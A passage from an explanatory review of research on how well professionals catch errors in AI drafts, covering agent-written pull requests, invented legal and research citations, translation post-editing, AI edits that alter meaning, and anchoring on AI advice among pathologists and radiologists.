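Fourteen participants used the prompt shown in the label, and some of them compared it with the code line by line. Having the prompt could help reviewers notice missing content, because someone who sees only the code may not realise that it leaves out half of what the author asked for.

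### Flaws in code that developers merged

Many studies now use the public records of open-source projects to examine code by AI agents, which can write a whole change and submit it as a pull request. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that these records reveal little about how individual reviewers assess the code. But they show which changes developers accepted, and researchers can then use software to search those changes for flaws.

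Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, did this for 675 agent-written pull requests that dealt with security. They scanned the code before and after each change with Semgrep, a program that searches for patterns typical of security flaws. Developers had accepted or rejected 573 of the pull requests, and the results imply the following counts.

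| | Merged | Rejected | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep found a new flaw | 51 | 29 | 64% |
| Semgrep found no new flaw | 303 | 190 | 61% |

Reviewers merged about the same share of changes with these flaws as of changes without them, which suggests that they were not good at catching the flaws. The merged code included path traversal flaws, which can let an attacker reach files outside the folder that the program is supposed to use.

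These counts are weak evidence about any single reviewer. Semgrep raises false alarms, so a developer may have checked a flagged line and correctly decided it was safe. Developers also closed many of the rejected pull requests for other reasons, such as inactivity. With only 80 flagged changes, the data don't rule out that reviewers merged flagged changes up to about nine percentage points less often than unflagged ones.

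*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that developers took longer to review agents' security-related changes than their other changes, and merged fewer of them. Lack of caution therefore doesn't fully explain why reviewers miss flaws. The developers may have been cautious about security but unable to spot the particular flaws.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a larger comparison with results more favourable to agents, examined 37,623 pull requests submitted by five AI agents and by human developers from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 90 days of merging, developers had reverted, or undone, 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Suspected security flaws appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6%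 of the humans'.

This is good evidence against the idea that projects were merging large amounts of agent code that they soon had to revert. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. People may also have given the agents easier tasks. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code from three language models with code by human developers and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI code. Those models are now old, and their output had not gone through a project's review.

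Developers may also miss security flaws that they wouldn't have avoided on their own. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They wrote more working code with Copilot. Although the researchers had told them that security would count, none produced a fully secure solution in either condition, and many didn't realise that their final code was insecure. Most of these flaws would therefore not count as errors caused by the AI, but an expert who can't recognise a flaw in her own code is unlikely to remove it from an AI-generated draft.

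*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small study of 15 professional engineers, suggests that this weakness matters more when programmers use AI assistants. Engineers using an assistant thought about security mainly while reviewing the code, whereas developers who write code themselves can consider it as they go. More experienced engineers did not reliably do better.

### More code for each reviewer

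Many agent-written changes get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. Of these, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review, and another 7,625 had reviews only from AI agents. The remaining 5,350 (16%) had a recorded review by a person. Some developers will have read a change and merged it without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people is higher.

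Human review, when it happens, is often not independent. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects merge agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones, and the only person in the discussion is often the one who submitted the change. That person may have asked the agent for the code and could easily share its misunderstanding of the task.

When developers do discuss AI-written code, they can spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. This is compatible with faster merging overall, because changes that nobody discusses aren't counted as conversations.

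The most detailed account of review load, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the study, the company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of these were labeled as written by AI. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

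| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. But reviewers with twice the load probably didn't give each change as much attention as before.

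AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author, after adjusting for size and date. That interval includes waiting as well as reading, so much of the extra time may have been spent in a queue.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would not include bugs that nobody had found yet. The company's AI reviewers may also have caught some errors that human reviewers no longer looked for.

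### What tests can check

Programmers have one large advantage over doctors and lawyers because they can run the draft. A developer who doubts a line of code can give the program an input and see what comes out. Doctors have no similar way to test a line in a clinical note.

Much of this checking is automatic. A compiler or interpreter rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules. A type checker looks for data of the wrong kind, such as a name where the program needs a date. An automatic test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct answer. The faulty hexadecimal converter would pass a type checker, because 8 and 16 are both numbers, but a test that converted 255 would expose the error.

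Tests can also reveal missing content, which is hard to notice in prose. If a calendar program doesn't handle leap years, a reader may not think of them, but a test for 29 February will fail every time. The test also works equally well on the hundredth change of the day, when a reviewer would be tired. But someone has to think of leap years and write the test first.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models for programming. Respondents found syntax errors the easiest to diagnose. The hardest were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and overlooked edge cases (unusual inputs the code should have handled).

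*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of how often wrong code passes tests. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems from open-source projects and are graded by the projects' tests. When other researchers strengthened those tests, 2,682 of the 14,446 fixes that had passed (18.6%) failed. The true share of wrong fixes may be much lower, because the stronger tests sometimes demand more than the original problem report did. This may be true of 32 of the 55 wrong fixes that Shen and colleagues examined closely. AI reviewers that could run the code still accepted at least 45% of the 55.

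Security flaws are especially likely to pass ordinary tests, because those tests check that a program does what its users want but don't check what an attacker could make it do. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) call a repair a "fake fix" if it passes the visible tests but leaves the vulnerability in place. People write fake fixes too. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, the only two came from students working without AI, although the numbers are too small for a comparison.

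Security scanners can find some of these flaws. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write programs for 26 tasks that invite common security mistakes. Two scanners found nothing wrong in 31% to 54% of the first drafts, depending on the model. The models then revised their code after an AI review, and in 15% to 22% of cases the revision introduced a new type of flaw. A developer who approves a revised draft without scanning it again could therefore miss a flaw that the first draft didn't have.

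AI agents often write the tests as well as the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that AI-written tests can run and pass but detect faults less well than human-written tests. If an agent has misunderstood the task, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, so that every test passes. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. That is a sensible way to save time if the tests are good, but if the same AI wrote them, the reviewer needs to check what they cover before relying on them.

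Human judgement matters most when the code alone doesn't reveal what the correct answer is. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) compared two kinds of planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a search that stops one step too early. Detection was much less consistent for bugs that break a convention of a particular field, ranging from 0% to 100% in a test with four models. In one example, a program that schedules aircraft maintenance waited until a part had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, when reaching either limit should have made maintenance due. A reviewer would need to know that rule to see that the "and" in the code should be "or".

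## What gets past lawyers, researchers, translators and consultants?

A lawyer can look up a cited case to check that it exists almost as easily as a programmer can run code. Even so, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that an AI made up, and over 800 of them involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

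Public failures like these prove that errors in AI drafts get past the people who sign them, but they don't show how often experts catch such errors. Few controlled experiments have studied professional writing, and most measure the quality of the finished text or the amount of editing. Their results differ by task. Translators who corrected machine output did at least as well as when they translated from scratch, while management consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a problem it handled badly.

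### Invented citations in court

The court figures come from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. With a few exceptions, it lists only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Most of the decisions concern people representing themselves.

The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, according to the AI vendor Vaquill (2026). More lawyers now draft with AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

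Specialist legal software also makes errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real legal documents before answering. The versions tested are now old, but Charlotin's entries for late April 2026 still name LexisNexis tools and CoCounsel, another legal product, in cases where lawyers filed invented citations.

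Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity for Wingate's order, and a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's.

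### How an unchecked draft became a court order

Wingate's case is unusually well documented because a senator asked him to explain it and an appeals court later reviewed the record. The lawsuit challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) says that the clerk used Perplexity to compile public information from the case file. Drafts in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool. This early draft received none of that review because his chambers mistakenly posted it as the court's order on 20 July 2025.

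Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors in the judge's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the statute that aren't in its text, and cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record. A clerk could have found these errors without legal judgement by comparing the order with the list of parties, the statute and the case record.

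The state's lawyers, who had good reason to read closely, reported errors two days later. The court posted a corrected order on 23 July, but it still cited an appeals court case that doesn't exist. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation the same month.

In his letter, Wingate blames "a lapse in human oversight" and describes a new procedure in which a second clerk independently reviews every draft and staff attach a printout of each cited case from the legal database Westlaw to the final draft. Requiring printouts is a good check because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. The letter doesn't mention the nonexistent case in the corrected order. In October 2026 the appeals court threw out the injunction that Wingate later issued and sent the lawsuit to another judge.

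If Wingate's account is right, we can't tell from the first order how well his staff catch errors, because nobody tried to catch any. The corrected order is more worrying because a fake case got through even though the court knew by then that the text was unreliable. The people correcting it may have fixed only what the state had complained about.

### Invented references in research papers

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a publication that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In all, the team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

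Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers to real publications. Some references fail to match even without AI, because their titles are garbled or their sources are obscure. The researchers therefore measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since before language models were widely used, and attributed the increase to AI. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

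Both teams examined PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but got very different results. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of its references were invented in August 2025. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz's team found one affected paper in 458 that year. As with errors in clinical notes, the result depends heavily on the counting method. Topaz's team counted only references it could individually identify as fabricated, so it probably missed some. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would include anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

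Knowing how language models work doesn't seem to be enough to keep invented references out of papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three leading conferences on language technology. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). That count is conservative, and manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references across all the venues in the study.

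Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors adopt an AI's mixture of real and invented citations without fully checking it. An author who looks up a few references and finds them could assume the rest are real too. Papers by small teams and by authors with fewer publications had more invented references. Extra co-authors may catch some of them, or larger teams may use AI less.

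The study also contains the closest thing to a catch rate in this literature. The researchers compared 2,241 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, with their published journal versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' invented references, so authors, reviewers and editors had together removed about 15%.

This low figure covers only the period between preprint and publication. It excludes references that authors deleted before posting the preprint, and papers that journals rejected, perhaps because a reviewer noticed a fake reference. It is still a poor result for an error that a search engine can usually expose. Corrections after publication are even rarer. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

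### Why public failures give no catch rate

When a lawyer finds a fake case in her draft and deletes it, no court hears about it. Public records therefore contain some of the errors that experts missed but none that they caught. Nobody knows how many AI-drafted briefs lawyers have filed, or how many fake citations the drafts contained.

If 800 lawyers each missed one invented citation, the database would show the same 800 misses whether their drafts had contained 80,000 invented citations, meaning lawyers caught 99% of them, or 1,000, meaning they caught 20%.

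The records also over-represent errors that someone else was likely to find. In court, an opposing lawyer gains by exposing a fake case. A published paper has no such opponent, and a client who orders a translation often can't read the original. Many court cases and few translation scandals would therefore be weak evidence of which profession checks more carefully.

### Experiments with translators, consultants and law students

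Translators were correcting machine output, a task they call post-editing, long before ChatGPT. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) had 12 translators work from English into four European languages at the software company Autodesk. All 12 were faster when correcting machine translations than when translating from scratch. To the researchers' surprise, the company's reviewers also found fewer mistakes in the corrected translations.

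Green, Heer and Manning (2013) reached a similar result in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, a controlled experiment with translation from English into Arabic, French and German. Post-editing took less time and improved quality. Both studies compared editing a draft with translating unaided, so they are good evidence that translators can benefit from drafts much worse than today's.

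However, the errors in those drafts were often clumsy and therefore easy to see. In *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators*, Yamada (2019) found that students had more trouble correcting newer, more fluent machine translation because its errors resembled those a person would make.

Drafts also influence the final text in ways that nobody would count as errors. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) found that post-edited translations used simpler language and stayed closer to the source text's phrasing than translations from scratch. The cancer doctors who edited GPT-4's replies to patients likewise kept most of the drafts' content. All of this research on translators predates their use of current language models, so it can't be used to determine what share of errors they catch today.

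The best-known experiment with consultants had a worse result. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and gave about half of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. They would reach the wrong answer from the spreadsheet provided unless they combined it with details from interviews.

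About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the answer right, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 and about 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. Because consultants were randomly assigned, the drop implies that at least one in six of those who would have been right alone got it wrong with GPT-4, and more than one in four in the group with the introduction. Evaluators rated the AI users' written recommendations as better argued, even when they were wrong, so a manager reading them would have had little warning.

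The result is mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, since GPT-4 is long out of date. But the experiment still shows what can happen when an expert works on a problem without knowing that it is beyond the AI's abilities. On tasks that suited GPT-4, other consultants in the study worked faster and produced better work with it.

The closest trial in law used students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned advanced law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Students using o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI handed in about as much as students without AI. The trial measured only the invented material left in the finished work, so it doesn't show what share the students caught.

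*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how researchers edit abstracts. Participants prepared an abstract for an imaginary conference, and other experts decided whether to accept it. When participants didn't know who had written the original, they edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, apparently because the AI's text was easier to read. When they did know, the difference disappeared, mostly because they edited the human-written abstracts less.

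Reviewers accepted edited abstracts of both kinds at similar rates, so the lighter editing may have been reasonable. But as with clinical notes, the amount of editing doesn't show how many errors the editors caught.

### Edits that change the meaning

Many professionals write the first version themselves and then ask an AI to polish it. They may check the result only for better grammar and style, although knowing what they meant should make checking easier. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that such polishing often changes a text's argument.

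The researchers used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the original essays and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and they pushed different essays in the same direction. This happened even when the researchers asked them to correct only the grammar.

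One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. After Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it said that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, but still concluded, now without the "perhaps", that America isn't ready. The reason now contradicts the conclusion. An author who skims the new sentence could easily approve it, because it is fluent and its conclusion is roughly the same. Tracked changes would show the swap, but an author expecting only grammar fixes might not read every change.

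The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The researchers measured meaning with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, and these can also shift when only the wording changes. The models also received the expert's comments, some of which were about content and may have conflicted with the instruction to correct only grammar. The students didn't see the models' versions, so the study doesn't show how many of the changes they would have rejected.

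In a second experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took neither side. The model may not have caused all of that increase, because participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

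Abdulhai and colleagues also studied expert reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had classified 21% of the reviews as written or heavily edited by AI. The reviewers submitted these as their own judgements. Their scores were a full point higher on average, and they put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. It is unclear how much of the difference the AI caused, because reviewers who hand the work to an AI may be more lenient or hurried anyway.

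### Which errors a lookup can settle

Hicks sorts legal errors by what it takes to catch them. Her scheme also works for other kinds of professional writing if a row is added for edited prose.

| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A case or paper that doesn't exist | A search in a database |
| Outdated source | A ruling that a higher court has overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
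| Misused source | A real case cited for a point it doesn't make | Reading the case |
| Changed argument | An edit that reverses the author's reason | Comparing the edit with the original |
| Weak or missing argument | A brief that gives up a point the client could have won | Knowing the client and the case |

A clerk or a program can do the first two checks without understanding the argument. The other three take longer and require more knowledge. Hicks cites recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such briefs can read like ordinary legal writing, and every case they cite may be real.

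Court decisions are easy to look up because courts publish them in indexed collections. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genomics, contrasts this with links between gene variants and diseases, which have no comparable index. To catch an invented link, a reader would have to find and assess the evidence.

Lawyers correcting an AI-edited brief can fix errors that a search exposes but leave those they would find only by reading the cited cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The opposing lawyer admitted to revising it with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

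Charlotin's database suggests that courts, too, mostly notice errors they can find by looking up a citation. In early May 2026, it listed 43 decisions dated from 23 April to 6 May. Of these, 36 involved an invented source and 14 a misrepresented one, but only one involved misrepresentation without an invented source or a false quotation. Judges probably notice misrepresentation mainly when a fake case has already made them suspicious, or put it down to ordinary bad lawyering, though it's also possible that misrepresentation rarely happens alone. Zhao and colleagues think that in research, real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones.

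Experts can find it even harder to judge what a draft leaves out. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had a language model review research on changing food systems, a subject they knew well. The model produced a mainstream, politically neutral review when it chose its own papers from a set of 280, but a critical review that addressed power when it worked from the researchers' selection. Nobody had asked for either slant, and the two selections overlapped by only 20%.

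Both reviews looked competent at first glance. The researchers then edited the second one, and it grew from about 1,500 words to more than 3,300. This is a single case and the editors were also the judges, so it can't show how often other experts would find gaps in a draft. The researchers could see what was missing because they had already read the literature, but many people ask an AI for a review because they haven't read it.

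## Why does seeing the draft first change the expert's judgement, and does judging first help?

Experts often open a draft before they have formed their own view, and the draft then influences that view. The researchers who edited the AI's literature review had formed theirs first. In one experiment, pathology experts gave an AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one.

Asking experts to judge first seems to weaken the draft's influence, but it also makes them more likely to ignore good advice. In two studies that assigned clinicians to see the AI's answer before or after giving their own, those who judged first were no more accurate overall.

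### What a draft does to a judgement

A draft gives the expert a starting value, which can anchor their judgement. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. Researchers have measured this effect in experts by comparing their estimates with and without an AI's figure.

A draft also directs attention to whatever it mentions. The evidence includes eye tracking in mammography and the comments of code reviewers, who concentrated on the lines their draft had covered. Merely naming an option can affect choices too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of an AI named treatment plans to avoid for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When it wrongly warned against good plans, the share of participants choosing them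 fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This doesn't show whether the warning changed what participants paid attention to or persuaded them, since they may have considered the plans carefully and believed it.

Seeing the draft may also lead the expert to ask "Is this acceptable?" instead of "What is here?" Saying yes to the first question is easier than answering the second, because a draft can be wrong or incomplete and still look acceptable. This shift is mostly inferred. The closest measurement comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which participants could decline to answer. They declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When accuracy earned them money, they still declined only 7% of the time with advice. This could be because they evaluated the suggested answer instead of the problem, or because they simply assumed the AI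 was right.

### The weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers often measure anchoring with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 70%, and after seeing it she changes hers to 55%. She has moved 15 points out of a possible 30, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her own figure and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

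The formula measures how far people moved towards the advice, but not whether they should have, so a weight of 0.5 isn't necessarily a mistake. If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will usually be better than either alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and a study in which family doctors gave an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54.

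The weight is also undefined when the AI agrees with the expert's initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. If the AI says 42% and the pathologist moves from 40% to 45%, the weight is 2.5, although she changed her mind very little. If she moves away from the advice, the weight is negative. Some researchers cut off values below 0 and above 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted.

Rosbach and colleagues use a version that divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the AI's estimate, so it always falls between 0 and 1. However, it ignores direction. A pathologist who drops from 40% to 25% after seeing the AI's estimate of 70% gets a weight of 0.25, as if she had partly accepted the advice. The measure also counts random changes of mind as reliance on the AI.

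Neither version of the formula works when an expert reads a finished draft without judging the case first, because both versions need the expert's initial estimate.

### Pathologists and the 25% threshold

In Rosbach and colleagues' paired study, published in March 2026, 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells first alone and later with an AI. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. The share is hard to estimate by eye, and it matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The AI was a working image model, highly accurate on about half of the images but substantially wrong on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

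The AI made the estimates more accurate. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. With the ten-second limit, it fell from 15.3 points to 12.2.

To count wrong reversals, the researchers looked only at whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), a participant whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong one. In another 29, a participant followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI reduced the average error but caused more harmful switches than helpful ones. This is possible because a change from 24% to 26% hardly affects the average error but can reverse the decision about the test.

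The 7% is a share of all estimates, so the comparable figure from the CORA study is 2.3% rather than 35%. As in the lung pathology trial, some of the reversals may just be experts disagreeing with their own earlier reading. The study had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how often this happens.

To measure the anchoring effect, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each participant's final estimate from their earlier estimate and the AI's. The earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, so final estimates were on average about 4.4 points higher when the AI's figure was ten points higher. The AI's estimate had less influence when it was worse than the participant's own, but it still had some.

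The AI's true influence is probably somewhat smaller than 0.44. A pathologist who looks at an image again may correct part of her earlier error without any help. The AI's estimate is often closer to the truth than her first one, so this correction will look like movement towards the AI even if she ignored it.

### Hurry, experience and confidence

Time pressure increased the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. It didn't change the number of wrong reversals, which was 19 with the time limit and 19 without. The estimates in those reversals were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 estimates in each group and a wide spread among them, the gap could be due to chance.

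Relying more on the AI in a hurry may even be sensible. The ten-second limit increased participants' average error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI. (This contrast was not statistically significant either.)

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimate for those with more than 15 years' experience was about 0.18 lower than for those with less than five, although only two participants were in the least experienced group. Relying on it less isn't the same as being better at spotting its errors, because someone who gives every suggestion less weight also benefits less from the good ones.

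Participants who were more confident in the estimates they made alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their final estimates had relied on it more. The researchers suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may make people follow it. But people could equally feel more confident because they have moved closer to a second opinion.

### Making people answer first

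If the draft influences experts because they see it early, one remedy is to make them commit to an answer first. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants, who were not experts. The participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the first step, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

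| On questions the AI got wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers on these questions, but participants who never saw a suggestion still did far better. The three steps didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

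The forcing steps made almost no difference overall, with participants finding the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these totals imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. People who stop to think apparently reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

### Radiologists who judged before the AI

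*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise them.

| | AI shown with the image | Own answers first |
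|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The first two rows cover only the findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree, because the correct answer was clearest there. Judging first seems to have helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, although with so few radiologists both differences could be chance. If the differences are real, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it would improve total accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings, which makes the trade-off a poor one.

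That calculation treats all errors as equal, but a hospital might accept several unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid one missed tumour. On critical findings, however, the radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately were hardly more likely to go along with it. They reported 67% of those the AI flagged, compared with 65% among those who judged first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Experts may already check the most dangerous findings for themselves.

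The study also has unusually good evidence that the AI's mark itself influenced the radiologists. The software put a red triangle beside a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much the same on the X-ray. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. They rarely changed their answers after seeing the triangles, so much of their jump must reflect real differences between the images. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a fairer estimate of the effect of seeing the triangles early.

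When the radiologists judged first, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they kept many errors that it could have corrected. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

Radiologists who judged first may also have been reluctant to reopen work they had just finished. Those who saw the AI's assessment immediately were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. When they reported a critical finding that the AI did not flag, they asked for a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% among those who judged first. These rates varied a lot between individuals, but they suggest that disagreeing with the AI early can prompt a check.

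### A language model as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. From December 2024 to January 2025, the physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned some to see the AI's analysis first and others to write their own answers, paste them into the system and then revise. The system compared the physician's analysis with its own and showed where the two differed.

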